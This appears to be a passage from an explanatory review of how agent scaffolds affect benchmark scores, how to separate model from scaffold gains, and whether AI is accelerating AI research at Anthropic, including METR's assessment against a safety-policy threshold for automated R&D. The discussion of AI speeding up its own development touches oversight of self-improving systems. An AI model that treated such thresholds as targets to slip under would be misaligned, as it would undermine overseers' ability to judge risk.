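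In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 gives the time as 30 hours, presumably for the same run. That is about nine times faster than the first run, but not necessarily more efficient. If the first team had 50 agents working throughout, it used about 13,000 agent-hours, compared with 30,000 for the second.

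These projects show what teams of agents can do, but not how much better a team is than one agent with the same amount of computation. A comparison from Google DeepMind comes closer to measuring that. AI Beat's *The Proof That Needed a Handoff* reports that DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician scored 48% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with 19% for the base model. The system combines parallel work with agents that review proofs, so the gain can't be credited to parallel work alone. It may also have used much more computation than the base model.

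### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will probably remain important or become more so. They also say stronger models may no longer need elaborate scaffolds, perhaps because the models will build their own tools as needed. There is evidence for both views.

On ordinary coding tasks, elaborate scaffolds now seem to add little. Across four models, Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 percentage points between Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks with each of the three scaffolds they tried. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's performance but nearly doubled its token use.

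The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goals. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with a person. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold called Schema that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema and 13.33% without it. Schema reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This inflates its score somewhat but is unlikely to explain the 82-point gap.

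OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, needed much less help. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default scaffold, although this result may not come from the same set of games. But the scaffold still made a large difference. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. That run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. The default scaffold apparently made the model repeat its reasoning.

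The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Most coding tasks in Liu and Han's tests fit within the context window, and developers train models extensively in similar loops. ARC-AGI-3 is less familiar, and it requires an agent to remember what it has discovered over many actions.

The parts of a scaffold also differ in how easily a better model can replace them. Planning advice and warnings about repeated commands compensate for poor decisions, so they should matter less as models improve. The Fermat runs fit this pattern, since the second team managed without a platform designed for mathematics, though it had a newer model and far more agents. A better model can't replace memory, because a model with fixed weights can't remember last week's work. EBR-bench suggests that better models benefit more from memory.

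Companies that provide models may also take over some of this software from agent developers. Several now offer compaction as part of their service, and Epoch AI uses those versions in EBR-bench because most users would have access to them. Developers would then write less of the scaffold themselves, but their agents would depend on it just as much.

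## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

Developers often release a new model and a new scaffold together. If the new agent scores 70% on a benchmark and the old one scored 40%, those two scores don't show how much of the 30-point gain came from the model. To find out, someone has to run the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one.

### The crossed design

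In a crossed design, an experimenter runs every model in every scaffold:

1. Choose the models and the scaffolds, including a simple scaffold as a baseline.
2. Give every pairing the same tasks and the same limits on tokens, time and turns.
3. Use the same machines and the same connection to each model, and block network access if the answers are online.
4. Repeat each run without changing anything, to see how much scores vary by chance.
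5. Report the cost of each pairing next to its accuracy.

Suppose the scores in an invented experiment are as follows.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| New model | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Gain from the new model | 10 | 25 | – |

Counting the model first gives it 10 of the 30 points (50 − 40) and leaves 20 for the scaffold. Counting the scaffold first gives it 5 points (45 − 40) and leaves 25 for the model. Averaging the two orders gives the model 17.5 points and the scaffold 12.5.

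The average is only a convention. The new model alone adds 10 points, and the new scaffold alone adds 5. The other 15 points appear only when an agent has both, and averaging splits them equally because there is no reason in the data to favour either one. The separate figures are more useful for practical decisions. A company that has to keep its old scaffold gains 10 points from the new model, while a company that already uses the new scaffold gains 25.

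With more than two models or scaffolds, an experimenter can measure how well each pair fits together. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, use this formula:

*I*ₘₕ = *Q*ₘₕ − *Q*ₘ − *Q*ₕ + *Q*

*Q*ₘₕ is the score of model *m* in scaffold *h*, *Q*ₘ is the model's average over all scaffolds, *Q*ₕ is the scaffold's average over all models, and *Q* is the average of all scores. For the new model in the new scaffold, the result is 70 − 60 − 57.5 + 51.25 = 3.75, so this pairing scores 3.75 points more than expected from the two averages. A negative result would indicate a poor match.

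### Chance, machines and connections

Many published differences between scaffolds are small enough to be noise. Liu and Han ran agents repeatedly on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share that changed when they reran the same agent. Switching models changed 26%. With 45 tasks, their test would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, but with 445 tasks it would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five.

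A single run can mislead even when it covers hundreds of tasks. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on the 445 easier tasks. The first time, no two of their three scaffolds differed by more than 0.2 points. The second time, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a gap that was statistically significant when that run was taken alone. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

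The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied these resources while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks fixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher without resource limits than with the strictest limits.

Fewer crashes explain only part of this. Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources prevented many crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, agents began to solve tasks in new ways, such as by installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of Python packages and, under strict limits, run out of memory before they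 write any of the solution. Other models write the calculation from scratch and need much less memory, so the limits can change which model scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

Connections between the parts can matter even more. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Liu and Han cite another example from *Claw-SWE-Bench*, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An experimenter who tried only the minimal adapter would have wrongly concluded that the scaffold was bad.

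Evaluators also improve their setups over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organisation upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together in February 2026, and that scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-ran key models and now shows only the newer results by default. Anyone who compared an old model's earlier score with a new model's later one would mistake some of the effect of the improved setup for progress in the models.

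### What comparisons of whole scaffolds have found

Gundlach and colleagues found some of the largest effects from changing scaffolds. They used results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), a public collection that covers nine benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks have a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold cut the cost of the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch would be equal to about two years of progress.

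They also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores. The benchmark and the price of the run together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold to the calculation improved the fit more than adding the model did. This finding concerns accuracy at a given price, so it does not mean that a new scaffold usually raises accuracy more than a new model does. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's difficulty.

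Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard without adjusting for price. They found about a 50% chance that overall differences between models are larger than those between scaffolds.

Their analysis also shows why a leaderboard can rank agents reliably without ranking models reliably. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs had a reliability of at least 0.93 on every benchmark, while the reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds.

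Accuracy often differs less between general-purpose coding scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the 8-point gap was close to statistically significant. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

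Other comparisons found larger differences in accuracy. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found GPT-5 scores ranging from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex. The leaderboard figures are weaker evidence because different teams submitted the runs and may have used other settings that differed too.

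The best scaffold for one model can be the worst for another. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks (*Finding the Right Fit*, 2026). The table shows results for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
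| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but Claude's fall from 36 solved tasks to 19 is much harder to explain by chance.

The records suggest that one reason a model may suit a scaffold is how the two handle shell commands that hang. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, so a hung command can use up the rest of the run without returning an error. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell commands in PI, which protected it from this problem. Kimi K3 did better in openJiuwen, which stops a hung command and sends the model a message explaining what happened. In one image-editing task, Kimi made the same mistake in both scaffolds. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and Kimi recovered, but in PI Kimi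 waited until the task's 40-minute limit.

### Why the findings differ

Many of these results are compatible because the studies compared different things, for example by using different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that people already use for coding. Nearly any scaffold would have looked excellent if the baseline had been a model with no tools.

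Vats and Golev also made their three scaffolds more alike before testing them, by giving them largely the same system prompt and the same four written guides to tasks such as debugging. This made the comparison fairer in one respect, but it removed some of what a developer would normally change. The small differences in accuracy they found may therefore not apply to the scaffolds as people usually run them.

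Comparisons between scaffolds also depend on which models are tested. Yao, Tan and colleagues tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, software and other tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, mostly because the model did very badly in Goose and another scaffold, Nanobot. When their published scores are averaged over all ten models, Goose is 3.4 points behind Claude Code, but without Qwen it is 0.2 points ahead.

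Stronger models tended to vary less between scaffolds in that study, and Epoch AI also reports that scaffolds affect weaker models more. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 5's 27-point range on Terminal-Bench 4. Even in the Harness-Bench data, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by 9 points between scaffolds in how often it completed every requirement.

A scaffold can also look better because of the tasks or the context limit. In Lewis's experiment, shortening old tool results helped greatly with a small context window and made no difference with a large one. Liu and Han gave their agents enough context for most tasks. One of their models ran out of context in 11 of 45 runs in mini-SWE-agent, which does not shorten its record, but the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too.

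Fitting a scaffold to a benchmark can inflate its score. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), software improved a scaffold by testing it with GPT-5.4. The scaffold then raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 8 points on the tasks used to develop the scaffold, but by only 3.4 on other tasks. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to another company's model and new tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) includes a scaffold that software had improved on the same tasks later used to test it, and warns against treating its score as a fair comparison.

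The difference in cost between scaffolds depends heavily on how researchers calculate cost. Liu and Han used each developer's prices, which are usually much lower for text that the model has recently processed. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of their three scaffolds cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. The extra spending on GLM did not clearly improve accuracy.

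The 40-fold token gap that Vats and Golev found is probably too large. With one of their models, Goose's reported total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is less than the 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions that mini-SWE-agent, an unusually small scaffold, sends with every request, so Goose's total may omit some of its use. In the Harness-Bench experiments, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, and Goose cost slightly more. Those experiments used different tasks and models, so they can't rule out the gap Vats and Golev found, but they make a general 40-fold difference hard to believe.

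### A large scaffold effect on ARC-AGI-3

The scaffold's effect can be very large when a task depends on remembering earlier discoveries. For example, on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without stated rules, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Together with the earlier scores for GPT-6 Astra, they allow a two-by-two comparison of models and setups.

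| | Standard setup | Setup for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

If the runs used the same games and similar settings, the newer model added 7.6 points in the standard setup but only 0.1 in the adapted one, while the adapted setup added 37.2 points for the older model and 29.7 for the newer one. The setup would then account for most of the combined gain, whether it or the model was changed first.

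Both models scored close to the maximum in the adapted setup, so the table cannot show that they are equally good there. Harder games might reveal a large difference. The games are also an unusual kind of task, so the result is a poor guide to how much a scaffold would help with an ordinary bug fix.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what frontier models can do. A standard scaffold tests every model under the same conditions, but it can still favour a model that happens to suit it. Testing each model in several scaffolds would reduce this problem but cost more.

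### When a model trains inside its scaffold

The crossed design assumes that an experimenter can change the scaffold without changing the model. This is less straightforward if the developer trained the model inside the scaffold. The model may have learned when to use a particular tool, how to write its commands, or what to put in a summary before the context window fills. These habits are in the weights, but some are useful only with the scaffold where the model learned them.

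If the developer in the invented example trained the new model inside the new scaffold, the model's 50% in the old scaffold understates what the same amount of training could have achieved there. The 25-point gain in the new scaffold includes both general improvements and learning to use that scaffold. Neither figure measures how much the model would have improved without the new scaffold.

Some developers train a model together with its scaffold. Cursor has said that it trained Composer 2 in the scaffold its customers use. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness." According to the employee, this training includes tool use, compaction and repeated checking, and OpenAI also shapes the scaffold around its models.

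Public experiments on smaller models show how hard it can be to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) compared several open models with the models they were built from. One of them, SWE-Lego, was trained to imitate successful runs in OpenHands. The table gives its success rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
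|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Gain, in percentage points | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |

When measured only in OpenCode, the training appeared to have made the model worse, mainly because OpenCode usually could not read the format of the model's tool calls. But the model gained even more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands itself, although the two scaffolds have very different designs. Most of what the model had learned was useful in other scaffolds as long as they could read its commands.

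Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise that the trained models' scores varied more between scaffolds than the original models' scores did. Another trained model, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The trained models did vary more in percentage points, but the original models had lower scores to begin with, so they had fewer points to lose. Moving from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, the original Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score and the trained SWE-Lego lost 29%, while the Nebius model lost 59% and its original model lost 44%. The data is better evidence that training can create compatibility problems than that it generally makes models more dependent on one scaffold.

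*Orchard* (2026) reports that Scale-SWE, another trained model, scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified but produced no valid output in any scaffold except its own. Orchard's model, trained on runs from two scaffolds, solved 20.1% of the tasks in a third, Kimi-CLI, where a competing model solved none. Training in more than one scaffold may help, although Orchard's model also had more varied tasks and teachers.

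RL may make a model less dependent on its training scaffold than imitation does. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested RL-trained and imitation-trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in a scaffold that neither had trained in. The RL-trained version submitted a valid solution 83.9% of the time, and the imitation-trained version 17.7%. *Harness-S* (2026) also found that gains from its training carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, though the model scored lower there than in its original scaffold.

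But in a controlled experiment, RL produced little improvement that could carry over to another scaffold. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same recorded runs from four scaffolds, using a slightly different RL method for each. On average, RL raised success rates in those scaffolds by only 0.48 percentage points for one version and 0.77 for the other, and neither version clearly improved in a fifth scaffold. Success rates differed by 7.13 points between the best and worst of the four training scaffolds.

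This does not show that scaffolds generally matter more than RL. The training was weak, and the agents solved only about 2–9% of tasks, depending on the scaffold. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a larger model gained 5.8 to 9.4 points from RL in three coding scaffolds. Li and colleagues cite another system, Polar, in which RL gains for the same model ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, a scaffold from the model's own developer, to 22.6 in Codex. Plausibly, the model could already use Qwen Code, and much of its gain in Codex came from learning to use an unfamiliar scaffold.

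Developers can also change the scaffold during training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method in which a separate model looks for repeated problems and proposes new tools and feedback while RL updates the agent's weights. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 6.4 to 12.6 points higher on three software benchmarks than one trained with ordinary RL. Part of the gain came from combining scaffold changes with RL, and part may have come from the teacher models, which also wrote guidance for the agent.

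### Is Claude Code an example?

Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. They suggest that Anthropic may have trained Claude and improved Claude Code together, but say they cannot establish this from their data. Claude Code could simply be a good scaffold for that benchmark. A better test is whether Claude gains more from Claude Code than other companies' models do.

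Liu and Han's results provide a weak version of this test. On their larger set of tasks, switching from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 2.0 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 1.6, while two Qwen models lost 1.8 and 1.4 points. Claude's larger gain is consistent with a special advantage for Claude, but the differences between models could be due to chance. The compatibility layer that other companies' models needed to connect to Claude Code could also have lowered their scores.

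Claude does not seem to depend closely on the details of Claude Code. Removing its file-editing tools, removing its shell and using a year-old version each changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one task out of 45. Among the scaffolds Li and colleagues tested, Claude Code was the best for Opus 5 on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but it trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's own Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra.

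These results are evidence against a large, consistent advantage from using a developer's own scaffold. They are much weaker evidence about whether the developer trained the model in that scaffold, since training in one scaffold can teach habits that are useful in others. A direct test would give copies of one base model the same amount of RL, each in a different scaffold, and then test every copy in every scaffold. If each copy did best in the scaffold it was trained in, the size of that advantage would show how much it had learned about the scaffold itself. No developer has published such an experiment on a frontier model.

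## Explaining why progress sped up

In 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale of model ability, began to rise about twice as fast as before. In late 2025, the best scores of Anthropic's models did the same. Researchers disagree about whether both changes have the same cause or the second happened because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

### Two changes of slope

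To study the first change, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a certain date and measured how well each one predicted the following six months. It repeated this as new models came out. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

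The earliest of these fits used only four or five models, and on each measure several gradually steepening curves also fit the data well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that its pace suddenly doubled.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), split the ECI trend by company. In 2024 only OpenAI's rate of improvement rose, roughly doubling. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so the frontier's trend almost matched its own. Anthropic's rate stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so it caught up and took the lead. As far as the public scores show, each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold increase in the frontier's pace.

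The second change also rests on few models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's progress several times and mentions about ten models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Two of the unreleased ones share a date with a public model and are probably versions of the same pretrained model, so the graph has fewer independent results than points.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

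METR published the most detailed outside study of the second change on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

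The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
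| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, so that its scores reflect real progress better. Outsiders have no good way to tell which is right, and the first would mean the speed-up was much smaller than it appears.

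METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, takes METR to be implying that the private case is stronger than the public one (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). That may be right, but outsiders can't check it, so although they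 can examine the AECI trend, they have to take METR's view of what caused it largely on trust.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a doubled pace as a warning threshold, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. A rule that depends on the difference between 1.97 and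 2 is hard to apply, because the intervals are too wide to distinguish them.

### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations have the most support, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Shape of a company's trend | When the change should come |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale RL | One lasting rise in slope | When that company begins to use RL heavily |
| A larger model or more compute | A jump, then growth at the old slope | When the larger model appears |
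| AI speeds up research | A slope that keeps rising as agents improve | Some months after agents become useful for research, at every company that relies on them |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A company could release a larger model in the same year that its researchers began to rely on agents, and both changes would add to its scores.

### Did RL reach Anthropic later?

nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change of slope is the same one that OpenAI went through in 2024, delayed until Anthropic also used RL on reasoning at a large scale. The two changes look alike. Each was sudden, each roughly doubled the slope, and growth was close to a straight line before and after.

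The first change also shows that the pace of progress can double without help from AI. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the ECI began to rise faster at least 18 months before coding agents were useful to researchers. Popst expects the faster pace to be temporary because, as in the small-base argument, developers are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting levels.

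Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, in early 2025, but the company's progress did not speed up until late that year. The RL explanation therefore works only if Anthropic used fairly little RL on its early reasoning models and sharply increased its RL compute afterwards. Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle this. METR saw internal data on RL and still judged AI to be the main cause of the current pace. But it thought other factors mattered more in late 2025, so RL could still have started the acceleration. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report favoured a non-AI explanation, which the company redacted.

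OpenAI's record is another test, because its researchers also have good coding agents. If agents were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI's slope should have risen a second time, but nostalgebraist sees no such rise. This comparison uses public scores, however, and including unreleased models can change the result. According to Mowshowitz, including more unreleased models at Anthropic raised the estimated speed-up there from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

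The most recent scores may mark the start of another change. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174. Mantell and Stewart describe this as higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. One or two high scores don't establish a new trend, but several more would be hard to explain if each company gets only a single boost from RL.

### Could larger models explain it?

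Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a new family above Opus, which used to be the company's largest. A larger model can produce a jump in scores that looks like faster growth. Suppose a company's score rises steadily by 15 points a year, and a larger model adds a single jump of 8 points halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would have a slope of about 27 points a year, or 1.8 times the true rate. The mistake becomes obvious only later, when scores rise by 15 points a year again.

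Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no change in slope, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay's analysis suggests both a jump and a steeper slope. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay started the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, the ratio was 1.69. A jump therefore accounts for some of the apparent doubling of the slope, perhaps a third or more of the increase.

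Model size alone does not explain the speedup, because the smaller Opus models also improved faster than their old trend. Without Mythos, the recent trend was even steeper, at 34.8 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Opus may be catching up through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. That pace could not last, because Opus would soon overtake the models it was learning from. dprkay also doubts that distillation is the full explanation, since Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

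METR is confident that compute growth did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. dprkay points out that METR may mean only the rate at which training compute grew, in which case one unusually large training run is still possible. Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth is too steady to explain a sudden change in late 2025, although one company's share could have changed.

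More compute for experiments could also have sped up progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and higher revenue pays for more compute. If Anthropic used much of that compute for small experiments, its researchers could have found improvements faster even though the final training runs grew no faster than before. Hiring could have had a similar effect. By dprkay's count, one of the 11 researchers that METR quotes called hiring the biggest factor, and another put it among the top two.

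### Has AI begun to speed up research?

Anthropic's staff certainly use AI much more than they did. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Tom's Hardware describes another Anthropic test, in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster training code lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips. Engineers have presumably worked much more on the code Anthropic uses for its real models than on the test code, so the gains there must be far smaller.

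This explanation has a timing problem. Researchers need time to learn to use a new agent, and their better ideas affect public scores only after another model has been trained. A model therefore can't have caused its own jump in ability, and any agents that caused a change of slope in late 2025 would have to predate it. dprkay finds that the explanation works if the acceleration started with Opus 4.5, which is earlier than Mythos. It works less well for the very beginning of the change, which METR also attributes more to other factors.

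The evidence fits a sequence of causes better than a single one. RL, or something else unrelated to AI's help, probably started Anthropic's acceleration, a larger model added a jump, and AI's help became more important during 2026. dprkay's guess is similar, with a pace of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and 2 times more recently. The research explanation predicts a slope that rises in stages, but the error bars are so large that a single straight line might fit the true scores.

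### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates training compute from software progress, meaning better algorithms and methods that get more ability out of the same compute. Their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. Doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one requires three units from software, so software progress must triple. If software instead starts at two units and compute at one, doubling the total from three to six requires five units from software, or 2.5 times as much.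 Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step concerns the work behind software progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone brings diminishing returns. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula from economics, with equal weight on each input:

software progress = constant × labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

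If experiment compute does not change, doubling software progress takes four times the labour (2²) and tripling it takes nine times (3²), which gives the range of 4 to 9. The range depends heavily on the exponent, as the table shows.

| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
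| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Cotra adds that a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the figure might now be around 10 times. Cotra compares this to a researcher who gets ten working days for each day that passes outside, which is much more useful than ten researchers who have to coordinate.

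The calculation assumes that the rate of progress has doubled and that AI is the reason, so it isn't evidence for either claim. It also assumes that experiment compute has grown at its usual rate. If Anthropic bought more compute than that, its researchers would need less help from AI. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, with software and compute contributing equally, software progress is only 1.8 times as fast, which requires 3.2 times the labour.

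Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the calculated 10, but such reports only weakly support that figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it nearly worthless as evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answers and framing, and because people struggle to answer this kind of question accurately.

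People can also easily agree to a number like this without considering what it means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold speed-up. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely for the models of that time.

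By the same formula, if AI makes researchers three times as fast (the median answer in METR's own survey of technical workers), software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.7 and overall progress by a factor of about 1.4. A valuable speed-up in people's daily work may therefore barely show in the trend in models' abilities.

### How agents could help to build better agents

AI could speed up its own development through each part of the process that produces an agent:

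1. Agents turn old code changes into RL environments, and write the tests that score each attempt.
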